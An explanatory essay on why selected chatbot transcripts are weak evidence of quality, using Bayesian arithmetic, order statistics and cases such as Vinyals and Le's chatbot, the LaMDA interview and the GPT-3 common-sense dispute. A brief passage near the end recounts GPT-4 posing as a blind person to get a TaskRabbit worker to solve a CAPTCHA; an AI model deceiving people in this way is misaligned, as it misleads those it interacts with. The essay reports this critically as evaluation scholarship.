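# Hand-picked chatbot transcripts as evidence of quality, and the evaluation methods that replace them

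## What a transcript shows and what conversational quality means

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with a person. A turn is one message by one speaker. A transcript is the written record of a single conversation, and a log is a collection of transcripts. Chatbots go back to the 1960s, when ELIZA, written at MIT, kept a conversation going by matching patterns in what the user typed. Developers often introduce a new chatbot by publishing a few transcripts, and readers then have to judge how much they can infer from these about the rest of its conversations.

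Task-oriented dialogue is conversation meant to get a definite thing done, such as booking a flight. Open-domain dialogue can be on any subject and has no set goal. Mathur and Singh (2018), in *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents*, make the same distinction between "goal-driven" systems and "chit-chat" models, which people talk to for entertainment. Evaluators can judge a task-oriented system by whether it completed the task, such as getting the traveller a ticket. Open-ended chat has no such test because, as Finch and Choi (2020) point out in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, the goals of the conversation can be highly subjective. People use present-day assistants for both kinds of dialogue. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the most common uses, and a request for advice may have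 a clear endpoint or none.

### Quality belongs to the whole spread of conversations

A chatbot in use takes part in a great many conversations, and some go better than others. "This chatbot is good" is a claim about all of them together, including the ones nobody has looked at. Let p(c) be the probability that a conversation c takes place between the system and its users, and q(c) the score that conversation would get on some measure. The system's average quality is then

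$$Q = \sum_c p(c)\,q(c).$$

Someone reading a transcript sees one conversation and can judge its quality, but learns almost nothing about how often the chatbot's conversations go that way. The chatbot's overall quality is undefined until someone specifies both how to score a conversation and how often different kinds of conversation occur.

An invented example shows how p can change which chatbot is better. Chatbot A solves the problems of 60% of fluent writers and 40% of less fluent ones. Chatbot B solves 50% in each group. If 80% of users are fluent, A succeeds in 56% of conversations and is better. If only 20% are fluent, A succeeds in 44% and B is better. Neither chatbot has changed, so which one is better depends on the mix of users.

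Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) generalize this point in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*. They argue that every evaluation measures an amount of some concept in instances from a population, and that the evaluator has to specify all four. In their example, a team wants to know how often a search chatbot produces stereotypes in ordinary use, but vastly overestimates the rate because it samples conversations from testers who were trying to provoke stereotypes. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that without a specified population, nobody can expect a result to hold beyond the conversations examined. They also point out that what users type depends on what the system has just told them. The population of conversations therefore depends partly on the system being tested, and an evaluator cannot feed the user messages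 from one chatbot's log to another chatbot and treat the result as the conversations the second one would have had.

The quality of a chatbot's replies depends partly on who is using it. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for help with writing, used a language model to translate the Chinese ones into English at controlled levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 models. The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but prompts with weaker organisation or vocabulary got weaker replies. For each one-point rise in a feature of the prompt's fluency (on a four-point scale), reply quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points (on a five-point scale). These effects are small, but a prompt can be weak on several features at once. Another language model scored the replies, and its scores correlated only moderately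 with those of human annotators (0.55), so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Topics matter as well. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* drew on 1.5 million conversations to find out what people do with the product, so it tries to describe p without judging q. Such a description goes out of date as topics shift. OpenAI later reported that the share of messages about multimedia rose to 7.8% after it released a new image generator in April 2026. A test set put together before then would have contained too few such messages.

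Conversations also vary in length. In a customer-service system covered by *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the median conversation had three messages from the user, and 24.3% had only one. Conversations in the collections that researchers use for testing can be quite different in length. The median in *ThoughtTrace* (2026) is eight turns, compared with two in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two widely used public logs. A score from short conversations may not hold for long ones. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) gave five models patients' real questions and follow-ups from a Reddit medical forum and compared the answers with those of physicians. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 by the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3. The gap between the two models grew from 2.9 points to 11.7, so a test of opening questions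 alone would have missed most of it.

Even with the user, the topic and the length all fixed, the result varies, because language models choose their words partly at random. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured by how much. They took complete instructions, such as a maths problem or a request for a piece of code, and had a program playing the user reveal them bit by bit over several turns. Average performance across 15 models fell by 39% compared with giving the whole instruction at once. They ran every conversation ten times per model and defined unreliability as the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile of the ten scores:

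$$U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

In the piecemeal conversations U averaged about 50 points out of 100. Those models are old now, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, some of them from 2026, that could look up documents before answering. Spreading a question over several turns lowered the quality of the answers by 11.7% on average and raised unreliability by 47%. The tasks differ from the earlier ones, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that models have improved. The wide spread matters to a reader of transcripts because a developer could print the best of ten runs and a critic the worst, and both transcripts would accurately record the same system doing the same task.

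### One model, three kinds of evidence

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) is a convenient case because it offers transcripts, a statistic and a vote as evidence of an early neural chatbot's quality. In this short paper, presented at a machine-learning workshop, Vinyals and Le describe training a neural network at Google to hold a conversation by predicting the next message from what came before. The network read a message one word at a time and then wrote its reply one word at a time, using each word to help choose the next. Earlier chatbots had mostly relied on hand-written rules for a narrow subject, but this one needed very few rules. They trained one version on chats from an IT helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Both systems are primitive by current standards and are now of historical interest.

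In one of the helpdesk transcripts, the user cannot connect to a VPN, a secure link to an office network. The machine asks about the operating system, the error message and whether the user is at home. It then tells the user to log in at a web address, and the user reports that everything works. According to the paper, the page did contain information about VPN access. The session is impressive, but the paper describes it as simulated, with a human actor typing the user's part, so a reader cannot know whether any connection had been broken. A second session, about a crashing browser, is weaker because the machine asks whether the computer runs Windows shortly after the user has mentioned Linux.

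The subtitle version answered some short general questions correctly. It said that a cat has a tail and four legs, has no wings and cannot fly, and that the sky is blue and a leaf is green. It also said that a spider has three legs, a centipede has eight, and ten minus two is seventy-two. It said it was a lawyer when asked about its job, and a doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le published these failures along with the correct answers, and put the lawyer and doctor answers under their own heading as an example of the model's lack of a consistent personality.

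The conversations printed in "A Neural Conversational Model" show that such behaviour was possible. This was worth knowing in 2015, because the network had no separate store of facts and, according to the paper, most of the questions did not occur in the training data, which counts against simple look-up. The conversations also show what some of the mistakes look like, and the one in which the model says it is a lawyer and then a doctor is still a good introduction to the problem of inconsistency. The paper says that the model can "sometimes" track a problem and give a useful answer, but ten conversations cannot establish how often. They were also hand-picked, which weakens the evidence further.

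Three publications chose different quotations from the same few pages of hand-picked transcripts. Griffin (2015), in *Google AI robot answers the meaning of life*, led with the chatbot's statement that the purpose of life is "to serve the greater good". The Next Web's *Google AI research features a chilling chatbot who hates children* (2015) instead focused on its answer when asked what was immoral, "the fact that you have a child". The New Statesman (2015) quoted its remark that it had no ethics.

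The statistic was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower being better; roughly, a perplexity of 17 means that the model was as unsure of each word as if it had been choosing among 17 equally likely ones. Researchers compute it on held-out data, meaning conversations that they keep out of training and use only for testing. On held-out film subtitles the neural model's perplexity was 17. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, reached 28. On the helpdesk chats the figures were 8 and 18. (The 8 and the 17 are not comparable with each other, because helpdesk staff repeat themselves more than screenwriters do.)

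The subtitle figure has an advantage over the transcripts because nobody selected the examples. It covers some 395 million words and punctuation marks, whether or not the model predicted them well. But the researchers computed it without having the model write any replies. They measured how well it predicted lines that people had written for films, and a model can do that fairly well and still contradict itself about its profession. Vinyals and Le made a related point about their own training method. They wrote that people who talk to each other are usually trying to exchange information over the longer term, not to predict the next message.

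For the vote, Vinyals and Le picked 200 questions and had four human judges compare their model's answers with those of Cleverbot, a popular web chatbot. The judges preferred the neural model on 97 questions and Cleverbot on 60, called 20 a tie, and disagreed on the remaining 23. Vinyals and Le described Cleverbot as rule-based, but according to *Can Chatbots Think Before They Talk?* in Communications of the ACM, it had been building up its stock of replies from conversations with visitors since 1997. The vote was therefore closer to a comparison of two ways of learning from data than a comparison of learning with rules.

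This count includes the losses and the total number of questions. Whether 97 to 60 could be luck depends on the sample size. The larger doubts are about what the judges saw. The researchers chose the 200 questions, so the result describes those questions and not what the public would have asked. The judges also compared single answers, which hides the fault the researchers considered most serious. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" are each good answers to the questions asked, and only someone who reads both will notice the contradiction. Cleverbot answered a question about the colour of the sky by giving its age as 200, so beating it is a modest achievement.

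Vinyals and Le called the design of a good metric an "open research problem". Three years later, Mathur and Singh wrote that Vinyals and Le's paper had relied on snippets of conversation to show that the model worked, and that the field still had no satisfactory way to compare two systems numerically. A decade after that paper, the survey *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, 2025) still listed robust measures of multi-turn conversation among the things to be developed.

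### The choices an evaluator faces

Anyone who wants to show that a chatbot is good must choose, knowingly or not, which conversations to examine, how many to include, who judges them, and on what measure. Vinyals and Le made these choices differently each time.

| Evidence | Which conversations | Judged by | Measure | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed transcripts | Chosen by the authors | The reader | None stated | 10 |
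| Perplexity on subtitles | Held-out film dialogue | A formula | Prediction of the next word | About 395 million words and punctuation marks |
| Vote against Cleverbot | Questions picked by the authors | Four people | Which answer is better | 200 questions |

Conversations can come from real users, paid testers, old logs or a program that simulates a user. Each source gives a different p. In *Screen Before You Serve*, the simulated users wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and continued for a median of six messages instead of three.

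The judge may be the person who had the conversation, an outsider who reads it afterwards, or a program. When Finch and Choi surveyed 20 papers on open-domain chatbots, they found 16 in which outsiders rated a system's reply to a conversation between other people, and only two in which the raters had talked to the system. Because those outsiders see one reply at a time, they can hardly notice a chatbot contradicting itself.

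There was little agreement on what to measure. In the same 20 papers, human raters assessed 21 differently named qualities, including fluency, relevance, humanness and engagingness, and 11 of the names appeared in only one paper. Several were synonyms, and Finch and Choi reduced the list to eight. But a chatbot can be fluent but irrelevant, or relevant but dull, so a developer who can choose the measure after seeing the results has a fair chance of finding one on which the system does well.

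The number of transcripts an evaluator needs depends on how much conversations vary and how small a difference the evaluator hopes to detect. It includes both the number of different conversations and the number of times each one is run. When good and bad runs of the same task differ by 50 points, an evaluator learns little about any particular task by running it once, however many tasks there are.

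## Why selected conversations are weak evidence

A developer who publishes three good transcripts has nearly always had more than three conversations with the chatbot. How much readers can infer from the three about the chatbot's average quality depends on how many other conversations there were and how the developer chose among them. Readers who treat the three as a random sample make an error called selection bias, which arises when someone chooses which examples to show based on how good they are.

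### Three good transcripts out of how many?

Suppose that chatbots come in only two kinds. With a weak one, 20% of conversations are good, and with a strong one, 80% are. A reader who doesn't know which kind a developer has built sees three good transcripts. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable this evidence is if the chatbot is strong than if it is weak. If the developer printed three conversations at random, the probabilities multiply:

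$$\frac{P(\text{3 good}\mid\text{strong})}{P(\text{3 good}\mid\text{weak})}=\frac{0.8^3}{0.2^3}=\frac{0.512}{0.008}=64.$$

By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio. After three conversations, someone who started at even odds should be 98.5% sure that the chatbot is strong.

Now suppose that the developer holds n conversations and prints the best three. Readers will see three good transcripts whenever at least three of the n went well. If each conversation is good with probability p, the chance of exactly k good ones is $\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, the binomial formula. The quickest route is to add up the chances of getting none, one or two, and subtract the total from one:

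$$P(\text{at least 3}) = 1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}-\binom{n}{2}p^2(1-p)^{n-2}.$$

In 20 tries, the weak chatbot produces zero, one or two good transcripts with probabilities 0.012, 0.058 and 0.137. These sum to 0.206 before rounding, so it produces at least three with probability 0.794. The strong chatbot falls short of three less than once in ten billion times. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.794, or 1.26, and a reader who started at even odds should move only to 56%.

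| Conversations held | Weak chatbot yields three good ones | Strong chatbot yields three good ones | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is strong, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 64 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.942 | 16 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.322 | 0.9999 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.794 | nearly 1 | 1.26 | 56% |
| 50 | 0.9987 | nearly 1 | 1.001 | 50% |

A reader may see the same three transcripts in every row of the table. A developer can produce twenty short conversations in an afternoon, which is enough to move from the top row almost to the bottom.

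Printing more transcripts doesn't help much if the developer also has more conversations to choose from. The weak chatbot has a 0.998 probability of producing at least ten good conversations out of 100. It would help if the developer printed a larger share of the conversations than a weak chatbot could fill with good ones.

Readers usually don't know which row applies to them, and even a slight suspicion of selection greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer printed three random conversations and a 10% chance that they printed the best three of 20. The strong chatbot then produces the evidence with probability 0.9 × 0.512 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.561, and the weak one with probability 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.794 = 0.087. The ratio drops from 64 to about 6.5. Nearly all of the 0.087 comes from the possibility of selection, because three random conversations with the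 weak chatbot would rarely all be good.

### When quality comes in degrees

Few conversations are simply good or bad. Suppose instead that each gets a score, and that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure them in standard deviations from the chatbot's average. The best of n scores is below x only if all n are, which happens with probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single score falls below x. The expected value of the best score is then

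$$E[M_n]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

with φ the height of the bell curve at x. The best of three lies 0.85 standard deviations above the average, the best of ten 1.54, the best of 100 2.51 and the best of 1,000 3.24. Each tenfold increase in effort buys less than the one before, but the first ten tries already make an ordinary chatbot look very good. If its conversations average 50 points with a standard deviation of 15, its best of ten will score about 73, and its best of 100 about 88.

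Developers can therefore make up for a weaker chatbot by generating more conversations to choose from. Suppose a second chatbot averages 65, one standard deviation better. If its developers print the best of ten conversations, that transcript will also score about 88, and nobody comparing the two transcripts could tell which chatbot was better.

Selection also favours erratic systems. A chatbot that averages 50 with a standard deviation of 25 has an expected best of ten of 88. A steadier one that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10 reaches only 75, though most users would be better off with it. The spread in real systems can be large. Laban and Hayashi's gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task would, on a bell curve, mean a standard deviation of nearly 20 points and a best of ten some 30 points above the average. (Real scores stop at 100, so this is only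 a rough guide.)

Some people who publish selected output also report how much they discarded. *GPT-3* (Gwern, 2020) collects poems, parodies and dialogues from OpenAI's language model of the same name, released that year. Gwern had read 50 to 100 poems from its predecessor, GPT-2, to find one worth showing. With GPT-3 and a well-chosen prompt (the text a user gives the model to respond to), it took closer to five, perhaps three. These figures are the impressions of one person, who both wrote the prompts and judged the poems. But they estimate how often the model writes something good, which readers cannot tell from the selected poems alone.

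### Where selection enters

Choosing among finished transcripts is only one form of selection. A developer or an enthusiastic user can select before, during and after a conversation, often without thinking of it as selection.

The easiest way to select good replies is to regenerate the bad ones. Most chatbot interfaces let a user do this, and the discarded replies don't appear in the transcript. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant described rerunning about one input in every four or five and getting "amazingly coherent answers". If a model's replies are good 80% of the time, a user who reruns each bad reply until a good one comes would average one rerun for every four inputs. Without reruns, only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of ten-turn conversations with such a model would have no bad replies, but allowing one rerun per turn would raise this to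 0.96¹⁰, or 66%. Selecting turn by turn therefore takes far less work than repeating whole conversations until one goes well.

Another participant gave GPT-3 a small logic problem about invented creatures. The first reply was impressive, but several reruns produced "a bunch of nonsense". The participant concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but thought it was supposed to act dumb. The replies could equally support the conclusion that the first was luck, but a reader shown only that one would have had no reason to doubt GPT-3's logic.

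Someone selecting transcripts can also choose among prompts. A blogger who had published many GPT-3 texts wrote in *GPT-3* (2020) that slightly different prompts can produce text of radically different quality, and demonstrated this by running four versions of a story prompt five times each, for a total of 20 stories. Anyone who shows only the best of the 20 has had as many tries as the developer in the fourth row of the table, even though each prompt was run only five times.

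The person typing can also steer the conversation, as the actor in Vinyals and Le's helpdesk session could. A more famous case is the interview with LaMDA, a chatbot Google had built but not released. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job was to find out whether LaMDA's answers were prejudiced, became convinced that it was sentient. He published an edited conversation as evidence. The conversation spread quickly, and Google put him on paid leave.

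Early in that conversation, Lemoine says he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if this is true. LaMDA agrees. Later Lemoine explains that the purpose of the conversation is "to convince more engineers that you are a person", and asks several times which other topics would help make the case. A program trained to continue a conversation plausibly would be likely to go along with such questions whether or not it had an inner life. The questions therefore make the striking answers more likely under both hypotheses, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to one.

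The interview was also a composite. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), an internal version for colleagues, explains that the text combines nine conversations, four that Lemoine held on 28 March 2022 and five that an unnamed collaborator held two days later. The two shortened the text so that a person might enjoy reading it in one sitting. They sometimes reordered the exchanges, because the original conversations strayed into topics not directly related to sentience. They also reworded some of their own questions and marked them as edited. They kept LaMDA's wording, but where they had typed "continue" or "go on", they sometimes joined the successive replies into one answer. In a shorter note at the start of the public version, Lemoine disclosed the separate sessions and the edited questions, but not the reordering or the joined replies.

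This is candid by the standards of published chatbot transcripts. Colleagues got links to the full conversations and were free to check them. But the assurance in both notes that nobody altered LaMDA's words does not address selection. A reader can see LaMDA's exact words and still not know what the other replies were like. Joining the conversations matters more than usual here because, according to the internal version, LaMDA's personality varied from one conversation to another, and a document edited to read well leaves this out. LaMDA seems to be one character with settled views in the interview, but nine separate chats might have given a different impression.

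Developers can also adjust the system until a chosen conversation comes out right. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions to move coloured blocks in a simulated world. Its fame rests largely on one long dialogue, in which it follows complicated instructions, asks what an ambiguous word refers to and explains its own actions. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, Winograd (1991) recalled working through that dialogue very carefully, "line by line". He said that a question close in form and content to one in the dialogue would probably have worked, but that other questions had only "some probability" of an answer. Winograd also said that nobody tried to make SHRDLU good enough to hand to a stranger who wanted to move blocks, because the pressure was to produce something they could demonstrate.

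Winograd revised his program until it could handle every line of the dialogue he published. He was selecting a program to fit the dialogue, and may have had no other transcripts to choose from, in which case counting discarded transcripts would not have revealed a problem. The published dialogue shows how the final version handled the questions it was built to handle. Researchers who train models avoid this mistake by testing on held-out data. A developer today repeats it by rewording a chatbot's system prompt until the conversation planned for the launch goes smoothly.

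Selection continues after publication, even if nobody intends it. People share what surprises them, as journalists did when they quoted Vinyals and Le's chatbot. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and one in 100,000 is extraordinary, it will produce ten extraordinary transcripts every day, and these are the ones strangers will see.

### True results that support a false conclusion

Selected results can mislead even when every statement about them is true, as an example from another field shows. Researchers who write programs to classify time series (sequences of measurements over time, such as heartbeat traces) test them on a public archive at the University of California, Riverside, and many report results for only part of it. To show how much harm this could do, *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) presents a passage from an imaginary paper about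 a new method called FQT. The usual method gives a new series the label of the most similar labelled example, judging similarity by how close the two series are at each point. FQT made fewer errors than the usual method on all 20 data sets reported from the archive, with improvements of 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points.

FQT, or "first quarter truncation", applies the usual method after discarding the first 25% of every series, and there is no reason to think this would help. The archive then held 85 data sets. If a win means an improvement of at least one percentage point, FQT won on 19 of them and drew or lost on the other 66. Its losses were generally larger than its wins, and on one set of medical images it was 23 points worse. The 20 data sets in the invented passage are the 19 wins plus one improvement too small to count.

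Every number in the passage is correct, and anyone who repeated the experiments would get the same results. Checking that evidence is genuine therefore does not protect against selection. Dau and colleagues do not accuse researchers who report on a subset in real papers, because an outsider cannot tell whether they chose the data sets before or after seeing the results. They praise one team for explaining that it chose 17 small data sets because its program was slow. They are not convinced by the more common excuse, lack of space, because a single chart can show all 85 results.

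Readers of these papers know that the archive exists and how large it is, so they can notice that 65 data sets are missing. For several years from about 2006, researchers had to pledge informally to test on the whole archive before they got access, but some still reported only a subset. Someone reading selected chatbot transcripts doesn't know how many conversations they were chosen from, and so can't tell how many were left out.

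### When a reader can correct for selection

A selected transcript need not mislead a reader who knows how it was chosen and from how many. If it is the best of ten, and quality follows the bell curve, the reader can subtract 1.54 standard deviations from its quality to get an estimate of the average that is correct on average. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, the economists Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) show that such a reader may be better off than one who sees a random transcript. They compare someone who sees n random observations with someone who sees the n highest of a larger number k, and who knows k. Each must accept or reject a claim, such as that a treatment works. One kind of evidence is more accurate if it lets them reject fewer true claims without accepting more false ones.

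For a single observation, the answer depends on the shape of the random variation. With a bell curve, the best of many draws varies less than one draw does. One draw has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten 0.59 and the best of 100 0.43, so after the correction the selected observation is the more precise. With an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24 where a single draw has 1, and selection makes the evidence worse. On the boundary lies the Gumbel distribution, for which a single draw falls below x with probability $F(x)=\exp(-e^{-x})$. For the best of k draws,

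$$F(x)^k=\exp(-k\,e^{-x})=\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-\ln k)}\right),$$

which is the same curve moved to the right by ln k. A reader who knows k subtracts ln k and is exactly where a random draw would have left them.

Known selection can strengthen or weaken evidence, depending on what the best conversations are like. Di Tillio and colleagues obtain their clearest results on how it can help for cases in which a better system's whole range of scores is higher, so its best is better too. In the earlier example, 20 known tries reduced the likelihood ratio from 64 to 1.26 because the weak and strong chatbots have equally good best conversations. A reader who sees only those learns almost nothing, even knowing the selection rule. Chatbot transcripts are often closer to this example. When someone asks for the capital of France or a polite email declining an invitation, a poor system can sometimes produce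 an answer that no system could improve on by much.

To correct for selection, a reader also needs to know the number of tries. The best of 100 is almost a standard deviation above the best of ten, so a reader who can't tell which they are seeing is unsure of the chatbot's average by about that much. In the model of Di Tillio and colleagues, uncertainty about the number of tries tends to hurt the reader, though selected evidence can still sometimes beat random evidence. Selection can even help a reader who doesn't suspect it, if they are strongly inclined to reject claims. Flattering evidence makes them accept more often, and they may gain more from the true claims they now accept than they lose on the false ones. Readers of a product announcement are often already inclined to be impressed, so this exception often doesn't apply to them.

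A reader of three chatbot transcripts doesn't know whether the developer has withheld 17 others, so the reader can't treat the developer's silence as a bad sign. In economics, Paul Milgrom's 1981 paper "Good News and Bad News" showed that sellers who can prove what they know about a product gain nothing by withholding it if buyers know they have the information. Buyers assume that silence means bad news, so sellers with the best news disclose it first, then those with the next best, until only those with the worst have a reason to stay quiet. If buyers of chatbots could reason this way, they would assume that every unpublished conversation was poor, and developers with good ones would hurry to publish them all. Even if a developer did publish thousands, most people would still read only a few, which somebody would have to choose.

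Readers who assume heavy selection can push developers into wasteful competition. In a model by Di Tillio and colleagues, a presenter chooses how many observations to collect, at a cost, and then reports the best one. Readers who can work out that number discount the evidence accordingly. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, the discount exactly cancels the benefit of selection, and the presenter has still paid for the extra observations. The presenter would do better to promise not to collect extras, or to let readers see how many observations there were. A developer who says "these were our first three conversations" is making such a promise, but its value depends on whether anyone can check it.

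Few developers could say how many tries they made. They don't record the afternoon they spent getting to know the system, the prompts they gave up on after one bad reply, or what colleagues tried. Some people disclose how they selected the responses but not how many they tried. In *The Generative Age*, a blogger introduces a GPT-3 conversation between imitations of a podcaster and a Roman emperor by saying that the best responses were picked. Readers therefore know not to take the conversation as typical, but they can't judge how far from typical it is without knowing how many responses the blogger discarded.

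### Choosing the failures instead

Lemon-picking means choosing conversations to show because they went badly. If 80% of a strong chatbot's conversations are good and 20% are bad, a critic with 20 conversations has a 0.794 probability of finding at least three bad ones. A weak chatbot would almost certainly produce at least three, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.26.

A dispute about GPT-3 that began in 2020 illustrates the problem. The model has since been superseded, but people make the same arguments about each new one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted to test GPT-3's common sense but could not get access from OpenAI, so a colleague ran the tests for them. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) printed six short stories that they had begun and GPT-3 had continued, all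 of them failures. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer whose suit is stained goes to court in a bathing suit. They concluded that "you can never really trust what it says."

The article linked to the complete list of 157 tests. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. All six examples in the article were failures, compared with 45% of the tests on the full list. Even a model that failed on only 5% of such prompts would produce six or more failures in 157 independent tries about four times out of five.

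The list also doesn't measure GPT-3's usual failure rate. Marcus and Davis designed the stories to be hard for systems like GPT-3. They first tried the stories on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it continued reasonably, without recording how many. The list also contains near-duplicates. They explained all this and called the totals "essentially meaningless". Publishing the list was good practice because it let readers compare the six examples with the others, but without a record of the dropped stories, nobody can correct for the earlier selection.

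Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to reply that it could solve the problems if they were worded differently, and gave an example themselves. When they added an introduction explaining the task and asked whether the mixture of juices was dangerous or safe, GPT-3 answered that it was safe. But they argued that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Gwern argued the opposite in the same year, saying that a failure shows only that one prompt was poor and that what matters is "whether any prompt works." The two sides were partly answering different questions, since Marcus and Davis asked whether users could rely on GPT-3 and Gwern asked what it could be brought to do.

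Gwern's rule is also a selection rule, and an especially lenient one. The reworded question about the juices has two possible answers, so guessing gets it right half the time. If someone tries four wordings of such a question and counts any success, guessing will pass 94% of the time. The person rewording the question also knows the right answer, so they know when to stop.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander ran the six published failures on a newer version of GPT-3. *My Bet* gives the model 4.5 out of 6, with four correct answers and half a point for the lawyer example. Alexander had done the same with nine failures of GPT-2, and the newer model got between five and seven right. He argued that each time Marcus pointed out a weakness, the next model or the one after it would correct it.

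Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning the whole collection, except for duplicates, on the newer version. It succeeded on 40 of 80 examples (50%), compared with 45% in 2020. They agreed that the answers had become less bizarre, but pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, which could reveal improvement but not deterioration. Some answers had got worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly worked out how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, but in 2022 it answered five.

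This objection is correct, and the effect can be large. Suppose an unchanging model gets each of these problems right half the time, at random. If a tester collects some of its failures and runs them again, about half will succeed, and the model will seem to have improved from 0% to 50%. With six problems, four or more would succeed about one time in three. Alexander's six examples could therefore have come from a model that had barely changed or from one that had improved.

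The full rerun is weaker evidence than it might seem. With samples of this size, a difference between 45% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The 2020 tests mostly used two settings, while the 2022 tests used only one. The critics also graded the answers themselves, strictly, and knew which system had written each one. For example, they marked the suggestion that someone without a spoon might ask the waiter for "a fork or a straw" as a failure because it included the fork.

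Marcus replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* and accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up. He and Davis had so little access that they had been "playing 20 questions", and any single example might not hold up. He cared more about whether the general weakness remained. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis, given free access to the upcoming GPT-4, would find many failures of reasoning within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. Since both predicted the same result, finding the failures could not have changed either's mind. A bet on how often GPT-4 would fail, on problems chosen beforehand by someone with no stake in the answer, would have been more likely to change their minds.

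Davis published another collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), and described it as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He added that, for one story, he had left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 gave the right answer. Adding such a note takes little effort, and it at least lets readers compare GPT-3's failures on that story with its successes.

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, a LessWrong user gave it 15 of the prompts from Alexander's post. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), it answered all of them correctly. Commenters objected that the prompts had been on the internet for years, so GPT-4 might have been trained on them, and some suspected OpenAI of including them on purpose. Another user had reworded a couple of the examples and reported that GPT-4 did just as well. Two examples are few, but reworded prompts are a better test, because a later model's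 success on the exact wording of a famous failure may show only that someone has fixed that failure.

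## How to use transcripts well

A hand-picked transcript is very weak evidence of how often a chatbot does something, but it can prove that the chatbot does it at least occasionally. If a developer claims that a chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, one genuine conversation in which it does so refutes the claim. If a critic claims that chatbots cannot write a sonnet, one sonnet by a chatbot refutes that too. Researchers call such an example an existence proof. It is still valid even if somebody searched ten thousand conversations to find it.

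### What one conversation can prove

A transcript works as an existence proof only if the chatbot was unlikely to succeed by luck. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question may be a guess, but a chatbot that multiplies two large numbers and gives the correct ten-digit answer has almost certainly calculated it somehow, because there are nine billion ten-digit numbers to guess from. Hidden attempts hardly matter when an answer is this hard to guess. Even if the developer made a thousand attempts and showed only the one that worked, blind guessing would have had about a one in nine million chance of producing the correct answer.

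Missing context is harder to rule out. In the system card for GPT-4, the document describing how the model was tested, OpenAI reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out programs. The model pretended to be a blind person. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that people who repeat this story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and that a researcher operated the web browser because the model couldn't. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a researcher also hinted that the model should lie. The story therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 could write a useful lie, but not that it thought of the plan by itself.

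Repeating a conversation is a good way to check for a forged or edited transcript, but it can take many attempts if the chatbot chooses its words partly at random. If a chatbot does something in 1% of runs, someone who repeats the conversation 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). A few failed attempts therefore don't show that the original was fake. A developer that keeps logs can look the conversation up, but outsiders have to rerun it, which is possible only while the same version of the model is available.

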